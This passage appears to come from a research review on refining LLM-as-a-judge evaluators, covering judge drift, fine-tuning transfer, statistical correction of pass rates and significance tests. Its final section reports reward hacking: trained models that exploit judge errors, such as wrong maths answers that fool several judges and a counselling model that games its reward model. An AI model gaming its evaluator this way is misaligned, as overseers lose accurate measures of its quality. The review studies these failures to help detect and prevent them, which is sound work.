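*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes detecting such changes by having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of "anchor" cases with human labels. Because the cases and labels never change, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. If the judge's scores change on incoming cases but not on the anchors, the system under evaluation has probably changed.

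But fixed anchors can't detect judge drift as Kleinkop and colleagues define it, because an unchanged judge will score the anchors exactly as before even if its agreement with the labels falls on unfamiliar cases. Detecting that fall takes freshly labelled cases, like the weekly sample of recommendation explanations, so a developer needs both kinds of check.

### Fine-tuned judges and new tasks

Early fine-tuned judges did poorly on data unlike their training data. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with four judges built on open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The small judges did about as well as GPT-4 on test sets that resembled their training data. But on MT-Bench, which includes conversations with several turns, they were right 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4. On pairs where the worse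 answer looked more polished, they were right 17% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4.

The small judges also barely responded to new instructions. Auto-J, one of the four, detected made-up facts in answers with 58.3% accuracy when its prompt asked about them and 59.6% with its general prompt. Rewriting the rubric can't improve a judge that doesn't respond to its prompt, so this kind of fine-tuning can rule out the cheaper methods of refinement.

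Some newer results suggest that weak attention to criteria remains a problem. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench while keeping the conversations and replies the same. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed every verdict, but verdicts changed in only 16.8% of the pairs in one set and 32.2% in another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures.

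In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) tested how fine-tuned judges handle new criteria. They trained judges on a large collection of answers with rubrics and scores, all produced by GPT models. They then tested the judges on a set made by a similar process and on FLASK, which has human scores and different criteria. The table shows the judges' correlation with the reference scores in English for two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque.

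| Judge | Similar test, before | Similar test, after | FLASK, before | FLASK, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 0.526 | 0.841 | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| 70B | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.594 | 0.440 |

Fine-tuning helped the small judge on both tests but made the large one worse on FLASK. Another table in the paper gives the large judge's starting correlation on FLASK as 0.524, but the loss is still clear with that figure. With each pass through the training data, the large judge gave the top score more often. It became slightly better at judging conciseness and readability, but worse at judging logic, factual accuracy and harmlessness. The small judge's correlation on FLASK improved, but its squared error also rose. GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.684 on FLASK without any fine-tuning.

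FLASK differs from the training data in both its criteria and who gave the scores, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Either way, a developer who had looked only at the test similar to the training data would have replaced the better large judge with a worse one.

### Newer answers and unseen questions

Fine-tuned judges transfer better when the task stays the same and only the questions or answers are new. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from a pair. One set of solutions came from older, weaker models and another from newer, stronger ones. The table shows results for a Mistral-24B judge trained with DPO. The judge sees each pair in both orders and must pick the right solution both times to be counted as correct, so random guessing would score about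 25%.

| Training | Older answers, unseen questions | Newer answers, unseen questions | Newer answers, training questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% | 37.7% |
| On older answers | 68.6% | 65.4% | 72.2% |
| On older, then newer answers | 66.8% | 66.1% | 75.5% |
| On newer answers only | 66.3% | 69.7% | 79.1% |

On unseen questions, training a judge on older answers improved its accuracy almost as much on newer answers (27.3 points) as on older ones (27.8 points). Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained this way struggle with newer answers, and this judge was 3.2 points less accurate on them. But the untrained model was also 2.7 points less accurate on them, so most of that difference comes from newer answers being harder to judge. For all nine maths judges trained on older answers, covering three models and three training methods, the improvements on older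 and newer answers were within 3.5 points of each other.

Retraining the Mistral judge on newer answers still raised its accuracy on them, from 65.4% to 69.7%. (The paper's text gives a gain of 7.6 points, but its results table shows 4.4.) The retrained judge was only slightly less accurate on older answers, so it could replace the old one.

Continuing to train the old judge on newer answers worked less well than full retraining. Singh and colleagues recommend it as a balanced way to adapt, but on unseen questions it raised accuracy on newer answers by less than a point. A judge based on Ministral-8B didn't improve at all, while a Llama judge gained about half as much as it did from full retraining. The extra training was shorter than training from scratch, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the result suggests that when a judge is refined in rounds, it can matter whether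 each round starts from the last judge or from a fresh copy of the original model.

New questions lowered accuracy more than newer answers did. The judge trained on newer answers was 79.1% accurate on new solutions to its training questions but 69.7% accurate on unseen questions. The untrained model did equally well on both sets, so the unseen questions weren't harder. The judge must have learned something about its training questions, perhaps their correct answers. Even so, about three quarters of its improvement carried over to the unseen questions.

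### Is refinement a cure for poor generalisation?

Gu and colleagues' survey recommends iterative refinement, using feedback on an evaluator's own errors, as a remedy for imperfect generalisation. Results from Huang, Qu and colleagues and from Zubiaga and colleagues count against fine-tuning as a remedy, but they don't directly test the survey's claim, because the judges in those studies learned from general collections of scored answers.

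The closest test is a stretch of 51 turns in Kleinkop and colleagues' experiment, when the conversations had changed but the judge had received no feedback on the new ones. The paper compares the refined judge with the original prompt for 12 combinations of judge and method on three kinds of stream. The refined judge was still more accurate in 27 of these 36 comparisons, so refinement usually helped beyond the old conversations. Eight of the nine exceptions involved rubric synthesis, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how the feedback changes the prompt.

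The evidence is more favourable to the survey's stronger suggestion, that an evaluator can adapt through continued feedback. All 12 combinations were ahead of the original prompt by the end of the streams, but most had not regained their earlier advantage, and they needed human scores collected after the shift to recover. Refinement of this kind lets developers repair an evaluator after it has failed to generalise, but it doesn't make the evaluator generalise well. The evaluator may also give many wrong scores before developers have collected enough new feedback to repair it.

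## How much of the gain is due to the corrections?

Most studies compare a refined evaluator with the same model running its original prompt once per case. A gain over that baseline may come from the corrections, but also from a longer prompt, clearer criteria or chance. Simple changes that use no corrections can bring gains of similar size, and very few experiments have isolated the effect of the corrections.

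### Gains without corrections

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) at the company Composo AI tested several simple changes to an LLM judge on 1,753 cases from RewardBench 2. In each case, the judge scores four answers from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if the right answer gets the highest score. A tie for the highest score counts as an error.

The full-size GPT-5.4 judge succeeded in 71.7% of cases. Adding one sentence to its prompt about what matters in each category, such as whether the steps of a maths solution are correct, raised this by 3.0 points. The researchers wrote these sentences before collecting any data, without human corrections. Keeping the original prompt but scoring each answer eight times and averaging the scores added 9.8 points.

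| Judge | One sample | One sample, with criterion | Eight samples | Eight samples, with criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | – | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | – | 71.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 74.1% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 84.8% | 85.8% |

Developers can also switch to a stronger model. With one sample per answer, GPT-5.4 did 6.9 points better than GPT-5.4 mini. But averaging eight samples from GPT-5.4 mini did 7.5 points better than one sample from GPT-5.4 and cost only 1.2 times as much. Three samples gave most of the gain from averaging.

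Some of that gain depends on how the benchmark treats ties. Ties made up 20.4% of GPT-5.4's cases with one sample and 4.5% with eight. If every tie had been between the right answer and one other, breaking ties at random would have raised one-sample accuracy by about 10 points. Averaging may therefore help less when a judge only has to accept or reject an answer.

With eight samples, the added sentence lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on maths from 89.0% to 75.3%, although the model's overall accuracy rose slightly.

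Similar changes can improve agreement with people's preferences. Soumik gave judges a rubric, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and had them compare each pair of answers in both orders, recording a tie if the two verdicts differed. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, this raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant. Self-Taught Evaluators gained far less on MT-Bench from five rounds of training, but it started much higher.

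Averaging removes random variation in a judge's scores, so it works best on cases where the scores vary most. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, describe a way to divide a fixed number of samples between cases. After a few samples of every case, the next sample goes to the case with the largest value of

σᵢ² / nᵢ

where σᵢ² is the estimated variance of the scores for case i and nᵢ is the number of samples so far. If two cases have variances of 4 and 1, a budget of ten gives them about eight samples and two. In tests on HelpSteer2, this needed about half as many samples as the closest practical alternatives for the same worst-case error.

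Corrections are most useful for consistent errors, such as position bias, which averaging of any kind leaves in place. To test whether corrections helped, a developer should compare the refined judge with an original judge that has a reasonable rubric and uses the same number of samples. If the original judge has no rubric, the comparison may mostly measure the value of having criteria at all, as it did for AutoCalibrate.

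### Reference examples

Lail and Markham also put a scored reference answer in the prompt. This added 0.7 to 2.1 points with one sample, depending on the kind of reference answer. With eight samples, the effect ranged from −0.5 to +0.2 points. A good reference answer from a different category helped as much as one from the same category, which suggests that it showed the judge how to use the scale rather than what makes an answer good.

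This is only indirect evidence about few-shot correction. The researchers picked the examples at random and had GPT-5.4 score them, so the examples contained no human judgment and no information about the judge's errors.

Two papers tested giving the judge human-labelled examples. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), adding an example for each possible label barely improved agreement with humans on most tasks. One exception was Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement on the fluency of summaries, which rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. The paper's own alignment method improved agreement consistently. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) similarly found that examples did poorly compared with a statistical adjustment of the judge's ratings.

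These results seem to conflict with those of Jang and Silavong, whose examples helped more than rewritten instructions. The choice of examples may explain the difference. *Aligning Black-box Language Models* used cases on which people agreed, while Jang and Silavong looked for sets of cases that the judge got wrong.

### Correcting the average instead of the judge

Developers can also leave the judge unchanged and use human labels to estimate how often it makes each kind of error. They can then correct its overall results. Suppose a judge decides whether a chatbot's replies pass or fail. Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the share of good replies that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad replies that it fails. The judge's own pass rate, p, includes the good replies it passes correctly and the bad ones it passes by mistake:

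p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For example, a judge might pass 90% of good replies and fail 70% of bad ones. If 500 of 1,000 replies are good, it passes 450 of those and 150 of the bad ones, so the measured pass rate is 60%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. For a second chatbot with a true pass rate of 60%, the measured rate is 66%. The uncorrected figures would therefore show a difference of 6 points between the chatbots instead of 10.

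The error rates are estimated from a limited number of human labels, so the corrected figure is uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, using a judge with the same error rates. But that judge passes 30% of replies, exactly the rate expected if none were good, so the interval is cut off at zero. When the true pass rate is 50%, the same approach takes about 640 labels to get an interval that narrow.

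People could get an interval that narrow by grading a random sample of only about 385 replies, without using the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human grading alone. If half the replies are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, met their condition at any pass rate. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

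A method called PPI++ combines the two sources:

θ = ȳ + λ(p_all − p_labelled)

Here ȳ is the share of labelled replies that people passed, p_labelled is the share of the same replies that the judge passed, and p_all is the share that the judge passed in a much larger set. If the judge passes 63% of the labelled replies but 60% of the larger set, the labelled sample was probably slightly better than usual, so the formula lowers the estimate from human labels. The data determine the weight λ, which is close to 0 when the judge is uninformative.

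In the example with a true pass rate of 50%, 200 human labels give a margin of error of about 9 points with the Rogan–Gladen formula, 7 points without the judge and 5.5 points with PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers another method for cases with few labels. It limits the judge's error rates to a plausible range and estimates them together with the failure rate of the system being evaluated. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when it also grouped cases by the judge's confidence.

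### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula has one advantage over PPI++. Developers can reuse the error rates when the true pass rate changes, as long as the error rates themselves stay the same. That may not hold when they compare two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The measure of judge quality was

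J = q₀ + q₁ − 1

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. In this subject, applying one model's error rates to both could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. J is also the denominator of the correction formula, so a J of 0.09 magnifies an error in the numerator about 11 times. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a comparison.

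The formula also fails when a judge reports no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge reports failures in 2% of cases and never raises a false alarm, the corrected estimate is 2% / 0.2 = 10%. If it reports none, the formula gives zero no matter how many failures the judge missed, and only human checks can show the true rate.

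A more suitable use appears in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct the model's results for 65,704 pairs. Their confidence intervals accounted for uncertainty in the error rates and for differences between papers.

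Statistical correction is enough when a developer only needs an average, such as a chatbot's pass rate, and has suitable labels. It doesn't help decide which replies to block or reward. In the example above, the corrected total shows that about 500 replies are good, but not which 150 of the 600 that passed are bad. An adjustment can improve individual scores in some cases, for example when a judge is always one point too high. But an adjustment based only on the judge's scores can't distinguish a good reply from a bad one with the same score, so doing that requires a different or better judge.

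### Is the improvement larger than chance?

The held-out cases should be a random sample that developers set aside before refinement begins. They should not be chosen because the judge got them wrong, since the same judge, unchanged, would get some of them right on a second try. Developers who compare several prompts also need a separate set of cases for choosing the best one. *CALICO* (2026), a tool for labelling text, divides expert labels into training, validation and test sets for this reason.

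The original and refined judges should grade the same test cases. Suppose there are 50, and the refined judge fixes eight of the original's errors but makes three new ones, so accuracy rises from 70% (35 correct) to 80% (40 correct). The other 39 cases don't show which judge is better, because both were right or both were wrong.

If the update made no real difference, each of the 11 changed cases would be equally likely to be a repair or a regression. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible patterns, and 165 + 55 + 11 + 1 = 232 of them have at least eight repairs. A two-sided sign test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction:

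p = 2 × 232 / 2,048 ≈ 0.23

If the update had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 23% of the time. The 10-point gain may be real, but these 50 cases are weak evidence for it. With 200 cases and the same proportions, there would be 32 repairs and 12 regressions, and p would be about 0.004. The p-value also depends on the number of regressions. If the update had fixed five of the 50 cases and broken none, accuracy would have risen by the same 10 points, but p would be about 0.06.

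Many published tests are this small, including Databricks' evaluation of MemAlign on at most 50 notebooks. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a judge of an AI facilitator's contributions to group discussions. After the researchers rewrote the judge's rubric, its kappa with a human panel rose from 0.29 to 0.70, and it agreed with the panel's majority on 80% of 50 decisions (95% confidence interval roughly 67% to 89%). The researchers based the new rubric on a study of agreements and disagreements, so the result would apply to new cases only if the 50 decisions were separate from those they studied.

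Soumik estimated that even 400 cases are too few to reliably detect an improvement smaller than 4 to 5 points. The study also made 20 comparisons between strategies and original prompts. If no strategy had any effect, about one comparison would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Five did, and three remained significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

A single run can also mislead because a judge's verdicts can vary between runs. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found that disagreement between repeated runs ranged from almost none for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 0.25 for GPT-6 Luna. Developers should therefore rerun the original judge to see how many outcomes change without an update. They should also repeat the refinement, as Kleinkop and colleagues did, because different corrections or random choices can produce a different prompt.

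### Replacing the corrections

The most direct test would be to refine one judge with real corrections and another with the same cases after shuffling their human labels. Both would get prompts of similar length, with the same number of examples and the same mix of labels. Any difference in accuracy would then come from having the right label on each case. No results of this test for LLM evaluators appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026, but a few experiments on other tasks and some comparisons of judges' rubrics are similar.

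In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts for answering science questions, solving logic puzzles and doing arithmetic. Deliberately giving the optimiser wrong answers as feedback did not significantly reduce accuracy on any of the three tasks, compared with giving it correct ones. Leaving out the answers did reduce accuracy on the logic puzzles. The researchers suggest that the optimiser mostly learned general lessons, such as to reason step by step and avoid answering "unknown", and rarely learned anything from a particular question.

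The finding applies mainly to large effects. Melcer and colleagues ran each simple version 30 times, which gave a 79% chance of detecting a large drop in accuracy. They made only five runs of each version that tested new prompts on separate cases, which gave a 12% chance of detecting one. In an exploratory comparison, wrong labels in those separate cases did hurt accuracy on arithmetic. Correct labels may therefore matter more for choosing between prompts than for writing them.

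Wrong labels could do more harm when training an evaluator than when training a model to do arithmetic. A model can often solve an arithmetic problem even with wrong feedback, but it can't apply a company's standard for a reassuring reply unless someone supplies that standard. But shuffled labels would still show an evaluator the range of scores and how often people use each one, which can be a large part of what it needs to learn.

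Other tasks give mixed evidence. *iFlip* (2026) studied models that edit a text until a classifier changes its label. Random feedback raised the success rate from 50.8% without feedback to 67.2% on one task, but lowered it from 77.8% to 76.4% on another. *STEVE* (2026) found that feedback from failed cases improved prompts for three reasoning tasks more than feedback from other cases did. This advantage didn't last when the optimiser used only hard cases for several rounds, because the prompts became too specialised.

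Huynh and Shelby (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that adding representative examples and context to LLM judges' rubrics increased their agreement with people on essays and instruction following. A rubric rewritten after corrections may improve agreement only because it gained examples and context, so a fair comparison needs a rubric with similar additions made without the corrections.

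Han and Kim included such a control. Without using human labels, they had a model clarify the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most, and separately clarify an equal number of parts chosen at random from the rest. On news summaries, the targeted edits raised agreement between the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.074 more than the random edits did, but they didn't detectably change agreement with human experts compared with the original rubric. The random edits gave a slightly higher correlation with the experts, 0.516 against 0.494, though this difference may be due to chance. In this test, then, using disagreement between judges to choose what to clarify did not replace human feedback.

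Two other studies suggest that human judgments do contribute something. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, built rubrics from pairs of answers that people had compared. Its first version favoured criteria that often separated the two answers, regardless of which one people preferred. Keeping only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. The gain was modest, but it came from using the direction of people's preferences, and the researchers measured it on separate sets of 3,000 pairs.

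The effect was larger in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), where a judge assessed fixes for software bugs. A model's draft rubric followed the official fix too closely, so the judge rejected many other valid fixes. After experts edited the rubric, the judge accepted 93% of valid fixes, up from 66%, and 65% of the fixes it accepted were valid, up from 60%. The experts knew which differences from the official fix were harmless, and the draft lacked this information. But the study didn't compare their edits with similar edits by a model, so some of the gain could have come from general rewriting rather than the experts' knowledge.

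Developers can run the shuffled-label test on corrections they already have. They would repeat the refinement with the labels shuffled, ideally several times, and test every version on the same held-out cases. If the judge improves as much with shuffled labels as with real ones, the gain came from something other than the content of the corrections.

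## Does a refined evaluator remain accurate when systems are optimised against it?

A refined evaluator does not reliably stay accurate when systems are optimised against it. Optimisation tends to expose whatever errors refinement has left, including some too rare to matter in ordinary use. Updating the evaluator during training usually works better than leaving it fixed, but in the most direct test the system soon found new errors to exploit.

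High agreement on held-out cases can't show whether a refined evaluator will remain accurate under optimisation, because those cases are usually ordinary outputs. Optimisation favours outputs that the evaluator scores highly, which include both good outputs and ones it overrates.

### How rare errors become common

The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and a judge picks the one with the highest score. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10. For 98% of answers, the true quality is equally likely to be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and the judge scores them correctly. The other 2% have a true quality of 1, but the judge gives them a 10. On a random sample, the judge's mean absolute error (MAE) is only 0.02 × 9 = 0.18.

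The judge picks a bad answer whenever the n answers include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking a bad one | Average score of the pick | Average true quality of the pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 8% | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 28% | 9.3 | 6.8 |
| 64 | 73% | 9.7 | 3.2 |

Choosing among four answers is better than taking the first one. Choosing among 16 is slightly worse than taking the first, and choosing among 64 is much worse, although the judge's scores keep rising. If corrections remove half of these errors, the MAE falls to 0.09 and the average quality with 64 answers rises from 3.2 to 5.2, but with 128 answers it is 3.2 again. Halving the error rate therefore only doubles the number of answers it takes to produce the same drop in quality.

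Training a system against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score that model gives it, but the system's quality as judged by people improves for a while and then often declines (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking when the system exploits a particular flaw.

A judge can also be bad at selection without making any large errors. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Landesberg then measured how much of the possible gain from selection the judge achieved:

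recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best possible picks − random picks)

where each term is an average quality. Recovery was only 21%, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. If every model answers a prompt badly, a judge can score all four answers low and agree well with the reference without identifying the best one. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also gave tied scores in about two thirds of comparisons. In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties them, the choice is random and the expected quality of the chosen answer is 0.74.

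When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. This test was easier because it had only two candidates and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The gain was less consistent with four candidates. A developer who refines a judge for best-of-n selection should therefore test it on several answers to the same prompt. None of the agreement measures discussed so far requires such a test.

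### Revising tables with a judge's feedback

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested a loop in which a judge guides repeated revisions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables into HTML. The same model then judged the result, scoring it from 0 to 100 and listing errors, and used this feedback to try again. It regenerated each table seven times, giving eight versions. The test used 476 tables from financial reports (FinTabNet) and 272 from more varied documents (OmniDocBench).

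The judge had no access to the correct HTML. Kim used it afterwards to calculate TEDS, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a table's structure and contents match the reference. On FinTabNet, the average score fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last.

| Result | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average change, first to last version | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Tables that improved | 23.9% | 20.6% |
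| Tables that got worse | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Tables that lost more than 0.10 | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Average change if the judge picks the version | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Average change if the best version is picked | +0.019 | +0.026 |

The loop produced better versions, but the judge seldom identified them. Nearly 80% of its scores were 95 or higher. On FinTabNet, it gave both versions the same score in 42% of the pairs whose TEDS differed by at least 0.05. Keeping the first version of each FinTabNet table was better than letting any of five judge configurations choose. One of the five used a stricter prompt, which Kim had selected on 20 separate tables, and this reduced the loss from 0.006 to 0.003.

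To test whether the judge's feedback had caused the decline, Kim reran the loop with only a general request for improvement. On the 99 FinTabNet tables that both runs completed, TEDS fell by an average of 0.012 in each run, so repeatedly asking the model to improve a table was enough to damage it. The feedback did make the model change tables more often. The model left the table unchanged in 54% of regenerations with feedback, compared with 84% without it.

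Kim next told the generator to keep the existing structure unless the image clearly called for a change. In runs without feedback, this reduced the share of FinTabNet tables with severe losses from 3.6% to 0.8% but didn't improve average quality. In a smaller exploratory test, the instruction no longer reduced severe losses when the generator also received the judge's feedback.

The average decline didn't recur in later reruns, so it is less certain than the judge's failure to choose well. It also depended on the generator. Claude Haiku 4.5, which started with much worse tables, gained 0.092 over the loop, while Kimi K2.6, which started with the best, lost 0.064. Some of the apparent damage came from differences in format between the judge's feedback and the reference HTML. For example, the feedback called for section labels to span the whole table, while the reference kept them in the first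 column. Corrections from people who knew the dataset's conventions might have fixed that error, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Training a model against a judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model solve school maths problems, judge its own answers without a reference solution, and learn from the verdicts through DPO. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between the two shares barely changed.

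Other judges also accepted many of the wrong answers. Zhou formed a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that passed an answer only if all three accepted it. The panel passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer without writing out its reasoning. This matters because the model's accuracy limits how far a judge can overstate it. If a is the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge passes and t the share of correct answers that it passes, then

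pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t)

Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the maximum gap is 80 points, and training produced a gap of 74 points. When the model could reason step by step and started with an accuracy of 84%, the gap was only about 9 points.

Zhou found a remedy that needs no corrections. A judge told to recompute the answer still passed 71.9% of wrong answers, because the answer it saw influenced it. Making the judge commit to its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%, and the errors did not return when this version supplied the rewards. Changing how a judge works can therefore remove a weakness that adding more judges of the same kind does not.

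### Refining the evaluator again

The usual proposal is to repeat the refinement loop on outputs from the optimised system. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this over four rounds. In each round, a language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model, standing in for people, chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a small reward model on these choices, then trained the language model against it.

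In the first round, long training drove the large model's scores below zero, but by the fourth they stayed positive. The best approach was to keep the preference data from every round and restart the language model from its original weights. Further training did not easily recover models that had already overoptimised. Improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. All the models were small, and the simulated people never disagreed or overlooked anything, so the results may be better than a developer would get with real corrections.

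Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling model using a Sword Health reward model that had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward kept rising, but the counselling model's score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in training. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

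The researchers then added about 15,000 pairs targeting the exploited behaviours to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. The counselling model again improved at first and then declined, mostly because it found new exploits, although retraining on discovered failures had made REFORM's reward models more robust to altered answers. The counselling reward model's accuracy on its ordinary test set was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so this test did not detect either failure. The new pairs came from the old reward model's scores and an LLM judge's checks, so fresh judgments from psychologists might have helped more.

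*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that much longer training on a repaired reward can also worsen results, as it did in a simulation of glucose monitoring. In a simulated pandemic, longer training improved the results further. The paper recommends training for no longer than during the repair itself.

### Changing the criteria during training

Developers can add criteria while the system is learning instead of retraining a reward model. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) describes a method for this called OnlineRubrics, which starts from a human-written rubric for each prompt. During training, a language model compares the current model's answers with those of an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria, without further human corrections.

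Baldo and colleagues instead left the reward model fixed and added penalties. In their method, Dynalize, an LLM examines 32 recent answers every five training steps, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes at most one new penalty. The reward for answer y to prompt x becomes

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σ hⱼ(x, y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score, hⱼ is 1 if a judge finds habit j in the answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. An answer that shows three of the habits therefore loses 1.5 points. The method drops a penalty once the model stops triggering it.

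| Method and test | Fixed evaluator | Updated during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OnlineRubrics, AlpacaEval | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| OnlineRubrics, AlpacaEval adjusted for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| OnlineRubrics, science questions (GPQA) | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| OnlineRubrics, maths problems (GSM8K) | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Dynalize, counselling (MindEval) | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Dynalize, creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 56.0 | 60.8 |

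The updated evaluators did better on every test, but OnlineRubrics' largest gain shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 when adjusted for length, and its gains on questions with checkable answers are small. Adding a fixed list of general requirements lowered the AlpacaEval score to 44.4%, so having more criteria doesn't by itself explain OnlineRubrics' results. Dynalize's advantage on MindEval is somewhat uncertain because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the test, but a second judge, Kimi K3, also favoured Dynalize by a similar margin.

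*RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of a single rubric update by continuing training from the same checkpoint with either the original or the revised rubric. The revised rubric's advantage grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20, but 20 steps are too few to show whether the system would later exploit the new rubric too.

Better criteria don't help much if the judge misapplies them. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained with a weak medical judge. Among the criteria the judge newly credited, the share that the answers didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet judges that worked without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric itself must have left out something important.

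Developers need a measure that the training doesn't reward to notice such problems. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. A growing gap between the judge's scores and the panel's suggests that the system is exploiting the judge. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that it isn't, because Zhou's wrong answers fooled several model families at once.

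### Errors that an overseer cannot recognise

All these methods depend on someone or something recognising the errors. Zhou derives a limit for the judge that commits to its own answer before comparing. It passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

f ≤ 1 − s

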